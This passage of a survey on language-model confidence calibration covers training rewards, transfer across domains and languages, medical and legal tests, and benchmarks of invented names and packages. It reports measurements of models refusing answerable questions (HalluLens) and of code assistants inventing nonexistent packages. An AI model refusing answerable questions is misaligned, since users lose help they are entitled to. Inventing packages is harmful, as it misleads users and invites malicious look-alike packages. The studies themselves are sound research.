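where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the confidence the model writes at the end. Because the Brier score is proper, stating the true probability earns the most on average. The reward for right answers has to stay, because otherwise a model could give a wrong answer with 0% confidence and collect the full calibration reward.

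*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. The first number is rewarded for matching the model's success rate across attempts at that problem, and the second for matching the outcome of that particular attempt. This applies the distinction between P(IK) and P(True) within a single response.

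Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model only on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives ECE, with AUROC in brackets. For CALIBER, both refer to the late number. The RLCR rows come from Finlay and colleagues' own runs under the same conditions, not from the original study.

| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
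|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before calibration training | 0.208 (0.644) | 0.419 (0.584) | 0.276 (0.763) | 0.720 (0.592) |
| 7B, rewarded only for right answers | 0.211 (0.502) | 0.609 (0.503) | 0.317 (0.674) | 0.789 (0.627) |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 (0.753) | 0.149 (0.601) | 0.161 (0.814) | 0.546 (0.655) |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 (0.806) | 0.093 (0.585) | 0.082 (0.809) | 0.296 (0.669) |
| 30B, before calibration training | 0.137 (0.609) | 0.248 (0.626) | 0.298 (0.597) | 0.887 (0.583) |
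| 30B, rewarded only for right answers | 0.162 (0.528) | 0.400 (0.503) | 0.418 (0.509) | 0.942 (0.506) |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 (0.807) | 0.130 (0.618) | 0.144 (0.808) | 0.437 (0.670) |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 (0.797) | 0.025 (0.731) | 0.111 (0.857) | 0.399 (0.673) |

Rewarding only right answers raised ECE in every column and usually weakened the ranking too. Adding a calibration reward on mathematics improved ECE on all three sets of new questions, a better result than most of Yang and colleagues' probes achieved. But every trained model still had a higher ECE on new questions than on mathematics, and on SimpleQA, where accuracy is about 5%, ECE remained between 0.30 and 0.55.

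CALIBER was not best on everything. On SimpleQA, a method that rewards the model when a single late number matches a blend of the two targets gave the 30B model an ECE of 0.374 and a better Brier score. A method that rewards the model when the late number matches the overall success rate had the best AUROC on TriviaQA for both models, 0.840 and 0.868.

A low ECE in the training domain can be misleading, as results from a method that states confidence only before reasoning show. On mathematics, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost the best, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. The model had apparently learned to state about 80% confidence, its success rate on the training problems, whatever the question. A constant confidence of 80% would explain why its accuracy plus its ECE is 0.80 on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and why its accuracy minus its ECE is 0.80 on mathematics.

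Matching each number to its own target mattered more on new questions than on familiar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics fell slightly, to 0.024, but ECE on new questions rose in all six comparisons, including from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model on GPQA. They suggest that predicting success from the question alone teaches the model to pick up cues to the question's domain and difficulty, though they did not test this directly.

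### Training towards a different target

Both kinds of target reward a model for matching how often it is right. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that this treats a model that always gives the same wrong answer like one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Their method, CogAlign, samples ten answers and groups the wrong ones by meaning. If some of the answers are right, the target is

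*s* + 0.25 × (1 − *s*) × *H* / ln 10,

where *s* is the share of right answers and *H* is the entropy of the rest, with refusals counted as one more group. If five answers are right and the other five all differ, the target is 0.59 instead of 0.50, on the reasoning that scattered errors offer no serious rival to the right answer. If all ten answers are wrong and identical, the target is 0.25, and if they are wrong and all different, it is 0.

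The second rule is odd for calibration, since the chance of a right answer is close to 0 in both cases, yet the target is higher where the model is consistently mistaken. It still worked better in the paper's tests than the plain success rate. On the two training domains, trivia and common-sense questions, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.078 with this target and 0.148 with the success rate. For Llama-3-8B, the ECE was 0.075 with this target and 0.102 with the success rate.

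They also tested it on four question sets outside the training data, covering science, sport, multi-step yes/no questions, and harder school science. Averaged over all six sets, ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. That average ECE is below the error on the training domains for either model, so the error on the four new sets must have been lower still. The shift was mild, though, because two of the new sets are multiple-choice science questions, much like the common-sense questions used in training. The AUROC of 0.673 is also modest, so the confidence estimates became much more accurate on average but did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

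### Changing the model's answer probabilities

An operator who wants to use token probabilities can train the model to make them better calibrated. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* because, they write, fitted temperatures transfer poorly. They tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, medical exams and two science sets. The table shows the ECE of the probabilities for the answer options.

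| Correction | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature fitted on general instructions | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| Temperature fitted on the same kind of exam question | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| CALM, trained on general instructions | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

Using a temperature from another domain made two of the four models worse. The alternative, CALM, gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and constant shift, and fine-tunes the model at the same time. It chooses the temperatures and shifts to make the model's predictions on held-out text as uncertain as possible, while the fine-tuning keeps the model accurate on the training data. CALM needs no labels for the held-out text.

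CALM had a lower ECE than the uncorrected model on all four, but a temperature fitted on the right kind of question lowered it more every time. CALM also reduced accuracy, from 59.8% to 51.6% for Mistral and by 2.4 points for Llama, and results for those two models varied noticeably between training runs. The gains were smaller on free-text answers. When Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the average error of confidence scores based on agreement between samples fell from 0.085 to 0.067, mostly because of improvements in Mistral and Vicuna.

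CALM lowers confidence because its developers expect models to be overconfident. That suits the chat models in this test, but it would presumably worsen calibration where confidence is already too low, as it was for the trivia-trained head on LAMBADA.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* attributes poor calibration to training for too long. In image classifiers and in Llama3-8B fine-tuned on school science, ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The paper's method, EUA-Cal, saves the model at that early point and penalises the finished model for moving away from the saved model's predictions. It also uses the saved model's internal representation of each answer class to keep confidence lower on examples near the boundary between classes. The saved point is the one with the best results on validation questions, so the method still needs labelled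 data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a new subject can use the simplest part, measuring calibration after every pass through the data and not just at the end.

### Does ranking transfer better than scale?

A common summary of this research is that the ranking of answers by confidence transfers between similar tasks, but the scale of the confidence scores does not. Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic result supports this, and their Python and GSM8K results support it weakly, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.62. Their LAMBADA result goes against it, since almost no ranking transferred.

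Finlay and colleagues' results suggest that "family" is too narrow. Trivia has little to do with mathematics, yet CALIBER ranked answers to TriviaQA at least as well as answers to mathematics problems. For the 30B model, AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.597 before training to 0.857 after. CALIBER's Brier skill, which takes the change in accuracy into account, was 0.24 on mathematics and 0.26 on TriviaQA for the 7B model, and 0.23 on mathematics and 0.31 on TriviaQA for the 30B model.

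On GPQA, by contrast, the 7B model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC barely changed (0.584 to 0.585) and its skill was −0.04. The scale of its confidence improved but the ranking did not, which is the reverse of the usual summary. The 30B model's skill on GPQA was 0.16. On SimpleQA, both models' skill was far below 0, because a constant confidence of 5% would have scored much better than either model.

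Ranking therefore seems to transfer only if the model has a usable signal on the new questions that training can bring out. The 7B model probably had little signal about which graduate-level science questions it could answer, and mathematics training could not supply it. The scale transfers when the new questions are about as hard for the model as the old ones, and sometimes across a moderate gap in difficulty, as with the 30B model on GPQA. It transfers very badly when accuracy drops to a few per cent.

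### Which training questions to mix

Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. The mixed data helped most where probes trained on a single dataset did worst. The table gives each probe's worst Brier score over all seven test sets.

| Trained on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.151 |
| GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
| Both | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.126 |

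Training on TriviaQA alone gave the best worst-case result of the seven single datasets for all three models. GSM8K had as many training questions, so size does not explain the difference. TriviaQA has a more even split of right and wrong answers, which helps a probe learn to recognize failures, and it is the only large factual set in which models often succeed. Adding GSM8K taught the probe that mathematics problems are mostly easy for these models. The mixture did not help everywhere, though. For Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.138 on MATH, worse than either dataset alone. On MMLU, it did better than training on MMLU itself for gpt-oss-20b but worse for the other two models.

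Kadavath and colleagues' four tasks differed in format as well as subject. A good training mixture probably needs both kinds of variety, plus questions the model usually gets wrong. A probe trained only on subjects where the model does well has no examples of the low confidence it should give to a question from SimpleQA.

Even the mixture was overconfident on SimpleQA. It scored 0.040, 0.061 and 0.071 for the three models, while always stating the average accuracy would have scored at most 0.019, 0.030 and 0.038. Yang and colleagues closed the gap with a much simpler method. They fitted a step function, as in isotonic regression, to the confidence that each model stated without any training, using marked SimpleQA questions that were not in the test. The scores fell to 0.014, 0.027 and 0.022.

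## Specialised subjects and less-resourced languages

Most of the tests so far moved a model between trivia, mathematics and school science. A hospital or a law firm asks about narrower subjects, sometimes in a language with far less text online than English. Such organisations rarely have the answers marked right or wrong that are needed to refit a confidence score. Their questions are still ordinary questions with correct answers.

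### Medical questions and looking things up

Many medical systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Searching takes time and can bring in misleading text, so some systems search only when the model's confidence is low. This is safe only if the model is less confident on the questions it would get wrong.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical sets. MedQA contains four-option questions from US medical licensing exams, the medical part of MMLU-Pro has broader questions with three to ten options, and MedXpertQA has ten-option questions for specialists. The five measures were the highest probability of any option letter, the margin between the two highest probabilities, the entropy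 of the option probabilities, consistency across five samples, and stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval (%) | 72.2 | 80.8 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy with retrieval on every question (%) | 74.6 | 79.4 | 26.0 |
| AUROC of margin | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on the two sets where retrieval made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11.2 points.

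None of the other signals appears to have been informative either. On 200 of the specialist questions, consistency had an AUROC of 0.52 and the other four signals about 0.39. An AUROC below 0.5 suggests that confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers, but the subset had only about 30 right answers, so chance alone could move the figure by 0.11 either way. Elsewhere in the paper, margin has AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.51 on this set.

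If the margin ranks answers no better than chance, the questions that fall below a threshold are in effect a random sample, so a system that searches for half the questions will gain about half of the 11.2 points. It will gain less if the operator chose the threshold on licensing-exam questions and the model is just as confident on specialist ones, because few specialist questions will fall below it. When She and colleagues tried thresholds across the whole range, the best one made the system search for every question.

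She and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence signal with methods designed for shifted data, but the best AUROC was 0.507. One method trained a classifier that could distinguish specialist questions from exam questions but could not predict which specialist questions the model would get right. Recognising a new type of question is enough for the policy they recommend, which is to use confidence only in subjects where someone has checked it and to search by default elsewhere.

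All three sets are medical and differ mainly in difficulty and number of options. Correcting for guessing, as with the five-option drug questions, suggests that Qwen2.5-32B answered about 5% of the specialist questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest. If so, nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from unlucky ones. Even a signal that perfectly identified the answers it didn't guess would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

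Guessing explains much less of the result for larger models. She and colleagues tested the stated confidence of five such models on 200 questions per set.

| Model | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy (%) | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5 | 0.869 | 57.5 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0 | 0.842 | 45.0 | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0 | 0.815 | 31.0 | 0.532 |
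| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0 | 0.542 | 41.0 | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0 | 0.461 | 30.5 | 0.493 |

She and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds for all five models, but only the first three show it clearly. The confidence of DeepSeek and Kimi was already close to chance on MedQA, where DeepSeek made only eight mistakes. For Qwen3.7-Plus, guesses would account for about 8% of the right answers on MedXpertQA, far too few to explain the fall from 0.869 to 0.614.

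Reliability also varies within medicine. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) found that calibration and discrimination varied across eleven clinical specialties and six types of question.

### Graduate-level science

Agreement among samples worked better as a measure of confidence in science. Müller and colleagues ran 12 post-trained models on question sets ranging from school science to the graduate-level GPQA, with 250 questions from each set. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately ten times, judging it right or wrong each time. Confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. Answers varied more on the harder sets, and this measure stayed well calibrated on them. Stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models and was only slightly better in some reasoning models.

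This does not contradict the medical result, because the tasks differ. A model that rejects every option is right on three of four judgements, whereas the medical model had to pick one option out of ten. The medical model also tended to repeat the same wrong option.

### A famous statute and an obscure one

Legal questions allow a cleaner comparison, because similar laws in different jurisdictions can differ greatly in how much people write about them. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, wrote 60 questions about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 60 about the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. Most asked which article governs a matter, or whether a particular article does. She put every question in both English and Arabic, and the models could always reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. Because of usage limits on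 the free services, she collected 372 of 720 planned responses, and only 55 of these came from Gemini.

| Model | Accuracy, GDPR | Accuracy, Saudi law | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Changing the law lowered accuracy by 47 to 60 points, while changing the language moved it by at most 11 points, and GPT-OSS was more accurate in Arabic. The Saudi questions have the same form as the GDPR ones, and a guess is more likely to succeed on them because the Saudi law has 43 articles to the GDPR's 99. In the terms used earlier, the Saudi questions are therefore unfamiliar rather than hard, although Alrajeh did not search a training corpus to confirm this.

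Confidence was a poor guide to errors, averaging 0.95 on right answers and 0.84 on wrong ones. It averaged 0.91 on made-up citations, nearly all of which concerned the Saudi law. If the averages for right and wrong answers held for GPT-OSS on both laws, its mean confidence would have been about 0.94 on the GDPR and 0.88 on the Saudi law, and its overconfidence would have risen from 0.03 to 0.56.

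A smaller audit of chatbots on Indian contract law found a similar pattern. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 50 cases on settled law and ten on remedies, most of which depended on a 2018 amendment. ChatGPT got 46 of the 50 right and 7 of the ten, and Meta AI got 36 and 5. Each chatbot's mean stated confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10, and Meta AI gave at least 9 to all 19 of its wrong answers. Ten cases are too few to measure calibration, though, and the prompt told the chatbots to rule like a supreme court judge, which may have raised their confidence.

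### The same questions in other languages

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models on matched questions in 14 languages, so that the language varied but the facts asked about did not. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. Applications use them for tasks such as choosing a tool or blocking a harmful request. The table gives the average change from English for six of the languages. The last column shows the accuracy of the answers a system would accept if it kept the confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

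| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy at the English threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8 |

Across the 13 other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points but confidence by only 1.8, a milder version of what Ovadia and colleagues saw on distorted photographs. In Tamil, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 5% to 10%. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853, so a new threshold is only a partial remedy. Setting one with 200 marked questions per language brought accuracy on accepted answers back to 94.7% on average, but reaching 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared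 with 85% in English.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. An operator who chooses a model by its English score could easily pick one of the eight.

Accuracy also depends on who translated the test. Du and colleagues gave the models human and language-model translations of the same questions, and accuracy was higher on the language-model versions in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test in Tamil, the loss relative to English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language-model translation. Text translated by a language model probably stays closer to the English wording, so a test built this way can make a model look safer in another language than it is.

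### Local knowledge in Marathi

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on translated and local questions in Marathi, a language of western India. The models gave their confidence before they attempted each question and again after they had reasoned and answered. Kale used Google Translate to translate questions from English sets on trivia, mathematics and logic. Native speakers wrote another 201 questions from Marathi news reports that predated the models' training cutoffs. The table gives ECE for the factual questions.

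| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation changed ECE by at most 0.051, including on mathematics and logic. When the models gave their confidence before answering, ECE on the local questions was about twice as high as on English trivia for GPT-5.4 and five times as high for Claude. Attempting an answer first improved both models' calibration on the local questions but made almost no difference on trivia.

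A model can answer translated trivia by understanding the Marathi question and recalling a fact that it may have read many times in English. One of the local questions asks in which part of Nashik a tribunal halted tree-felling in 2022. Perhaps only a few Marathi newspapers reported the decision, so the model may have read the answer once or never, and fluency in Marathi does not help. Kale did not ask the local questions in English, but they would presumably be just as unfamiliar, as Alrajeh's result for the Saudi law suggests.

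The ranking of answers by confidence changed less than ECE did. GPT-5.4's AUROC after answering was 0.606 on English trivia and 0.579 on the local questions, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude's fell further, from 0.703 to 0.616.

Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Hallucinated answers, those with invented facts, had the highest confidence of the three categories, with a mean of 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after. These answers came from all the subjects, so the figures are not specific to Marathi. The sorting rule also inflated the contrast, because it defined a hallucination as a confident invention and put answers that hedged between alternatives in another category.

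### Lower accuracy or a different subject?

Any of these losses could come from the new subject or language itself, or from lower accuracy. To separate the two, the questions compared must be equally difficult, as in the earlier comparison of contract law with trivia. For Marathi, one could compare the local questions with obscure English trivia that the models answer correctly just as rarely.

| Study | What stayed the same | What else changed |
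|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues | Medicine as the subject | Difficulty and number of options |
| Alrajeh | Form of the questions | Accuracy, from about 0.9 to about 0.3 |
| Kale, local questions | Language, compared with the translated set | Facts, question writers, marking and probably accuracy |
| Du and colleagues | Content of the questions | Accuracy, by 2 to 8 points |

None of the four matched accuracy. Kale acknowledges that he cannot attribute the gap to locality alone, and he gives no accuracy for the local questions. Some of them may also be hard for other reasons, such as one that asks which city a politician visited in 2023 and accepts a single answer, although he presumably visited several. Ordinary comparisons between languages have the same weakness. For one model in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), ECE was 0.167 in high-resource languages and 0.271 in low-resource ones,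 but accuracy also fell, from 54.9% to 35.1%.

Du and colleagues came closest, because their matched questions show that changing the language caused the loss of accuracy. They did not check whether equally hard English questions produce the same overconfidence, but their results by task suggest that accuracy is not the only influence on it. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English. On safety tasks, such as detecting toxic text, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3, and in Swahili overconfidence on these tasks grew by 11.6 points.

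## Questions about people, terms and events that do not exist

Every question in the tests on medicine, law and Marathi news had a right answer, so a model that had never read the fact could still guess it. A model cannot correctly guess the side effects of an invented drug. Any detail it gives about the drug is an error, which a researcher can mark without knowing pharmacology. Questions with a false assumption about something real, such as Einstein's second Nobel Prize, differ because the model has true facts about the subject to draw on.

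Accuracy on questions about invented things is 0, so overconfidence and ECE both equal the model's mean confidence, and the Brier score is the mean of the squared confidences. AUROC cannot be calculated on invented names alone, because calculating it requires some right answers, but it can measure how well confidence separates invented names from real ones. Three large tests with invented names, from 2025 and 2026, recorded whether the model declined to answer but not a numerical confidence.

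### How PhantomBench makes up names

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 invented terms and named entities. Its software starts from real names in 17 collections covering medicine, science, law, events, places and creative works.

The software invents words by cutting real ones at common prefixes or suffixes and joining the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". To invent a term, it replaces half the words of a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones. "Nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry", and some results, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", contain only real words. For events and other named things, it takes a short phrase that recurs within a category, such as "Methods in" for conferences, and attaches a rarer phrase from the same category, which produces names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human".

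The software then searches the Dolma corpus for each name in four styles of capitalisation and discards any it finds. Dolma ends in 2023, so the search could miss terms coined later. Two people rated a sample of the names from 1 to 5. They found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated the invented events and other named things 2.64 for specificity, compared with 3.62 for real ones. Some of the invented ones therefore read like loose descriptions, and a model could reasonably interpret them that way.

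The benchmark contains no invented people, because Jung and Gonen removed names of people from one source to avoid privacy problems. People are also harder to invent than diseases. There are surely real people called Wilson Brown, so a researcher who asks about a made-up basketball player of that name can claim only that no such player exists.

The prompts ask about a thing's existence, meaning, date or place. All of them except the existence prompts, such as "Is 'X' a real term?", presume that the thing is real. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judges whether each response abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't. On 120 responses, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

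### How often models describe things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen ran six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the whole benchmark. The table gives the models' hallucination rates in per cent. In the existence column, the rate is how often a model treated the thing as real when asked whether it existed.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
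| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

On average, the models explained what an invented thing meant twice as often as they said it existed. A model that can deny that a thing exists may therefore still describe it when the question presupposes that it exists. There were exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted that a thing existed in 10.0% of cases but gave it a date in only 1.4%. On a smaller sample of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8% of invented terms as real but 29.3% of invented events and other named things, about the same rate at which it explained them.

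Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave explanations for 26.4% of a sample of made-up terms, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so for 50.9%. Training on a specialised field had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated less than the general version on medical terms (47% against 90%), while a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated more than the general version on legal terms (90% against 64%).

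The result for reasoning models is harder to interpret. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 4.1% of invented terms as real but explained 54.8% of them. At the medium setting, it explained 41.0%, but it often ran out of space before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only the responses it finished. It finished a quarter of its responses to the place questions about terms. The apparent improvement may come partly from which questions it finished.

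An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen manually reviewed 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. For example, a model might correctly say that it knows of no "Delta Air train crash" but then get the details of a real airline accident wrong.

### Models that refuse real questions too

A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, both common ones (at least 500 mentions in Dolma) and rare ones (at most 15). Many models abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Their low hallucination rates may therefore come partly from abstaining more in general.

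*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. It tested 13 models, most of them released in 2024, on two kinds of invented name. Software produced 8,000 names by mixing parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Language models made up another 1,950 businesses, events and products, which the researchers checked with a search engine. As a control, the 13 models also answered 5,000 short questions that another model had written from Wikipedia pages. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

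| Model | Mixed names accepted as real | Made-up businesses, events and products accepted | Wikipedia questions refused | Wikipedia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 7.3 | 52.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 39.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 19.0 |
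| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 | 17.3 |

Models that accepted few invented names tended to refuse many real questions. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the rate of accepting invented names, averaged over the two kinds, and the rate of refusing real questions is −0.82. Much of the difference between models therefore comes from how readily they answer any question, but they also differ in how well they tell real names from invented ones. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet refused the same share of real questions, but Claude accepted between five and six times as many invented names of each kind.

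Bang and colleagues call the refusals on Wikipedia questions false, because the models had presumably trained on Wikipedia. This is too strict, because refusing a question is an error only if the model would have answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and it would probably have been wrong on most of those it declined. The comparison is also uneven because the Wikipedia questions ask for one precise detail, such as who played flute on a particular song, while the questions about invented names ask for a general description.

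Counting only refusals also misses doubt that a model expresses while answering. Asked about an invented plant, a Claude model said it was native to Mexico, then added that it could not confidently say anything more. The test counts this response the same as a page of invented details with no hedging.

### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen tested whether models treat invented concepts the way they treat rare ones. Software can generate thousands of invented names, whereas someone writing questions about rare facts has to find the right answers.

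Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type, and concept type (terms or named things), abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with those on rare concepts (0.755) than with those on common ones (0.322). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by saying they did not know or by suggesting a similar name. On common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed and said the question did not apply to it.

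A cautious model would abstain often on all three kinds, which could produce some correlation by itself. But caution would also raise the correlation for common concepts, so the higher correlation for rare ones suggests that familiarity matters too.

This supports using invented names to compare models, or types of prompt, by how often they produce answers when they probably shouldn't, but not to estimate accuracy or calibration on rare facts. Jung and Gonen counted abstentions, so their data don't distinguish a correct explanation of a rare disease from a fabricated one. If a model explains 30% of rare terms and is right about half of those, its confidence in these explanations should average 0.5, whereas its confidence in explanations of invented terms should be 0.

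### Software packages that nobody published

Programming assistants face the same problem when a request names a software package that does not exist. If the assistant writes code that uses the package, it misinforms the user and also creates a security risk, because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that nobody can fulfil. Many name a nonexistent package, module or language feature, and others ask for something that theory rules out. They also wrote 91 solvable requests that differ from these by a small edit, such as replacing the invented package name with a real one. They tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and used another model to judge the responses.

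Sixteen of the 17 models invented something when asked to use dotenv-vault-lite, a made-up JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of the 17, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The table gives the percentage of responses with invented content, by model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretically impossible requests | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
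|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Increasing model size helped much more with questions about impossible algorithms than with those about invented names. A plausible reason is that textbooks and forums often explain why some algorithms are impossible, such as one that compresses every file, whereas no text explains that a particular package was never published. A model can infer that the package doesn't exist only from never having read its name.

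Models invented content most often when the names looked ordinary. They did so for 94% of the requests with nonexistent JavaScript packages, but for only 14% of those with a misspelled real name. The rate also depended on phrasing. Across the whole benchmark, it was 64% for requests presented as an example for internal documentation and 43% for those from someone learning the language.

The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, so the trade-off in HalluLens does not appear here. Either these models rarely refuse any programming task, or the real packages in the controls were well known. Controls with obscure real packages would be a stricter test for over-refusal.

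Dasu and colleagues had a judge record whether each response carried a warning, but did not ask the models how confident they were. About 66% of the hallucinated responses had no warning, and another 19% said that the thing might not exist but wrote the code anyway. The three models that hallucinated least included such a warning in 29% of their hallucinated responses, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. These figures are rough, because the judge and a person agreed on the label only 67% of the time.

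An operator can look up a package name in the public registry before showing the code, without relying on the model's confidence. This check misses cases in which the model attaches the invented name to ordinary code, and it has no equivalent for people or historical events. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstained on invented names, probably because the search found nothing. But a search may also return few results for a rare real term, and some operators can't allow searches for privacy reasons.

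### How a model marks a name as unknown

Models carry some information about whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in Gemma 2 2B and 9B using sparse autoencoders, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text.

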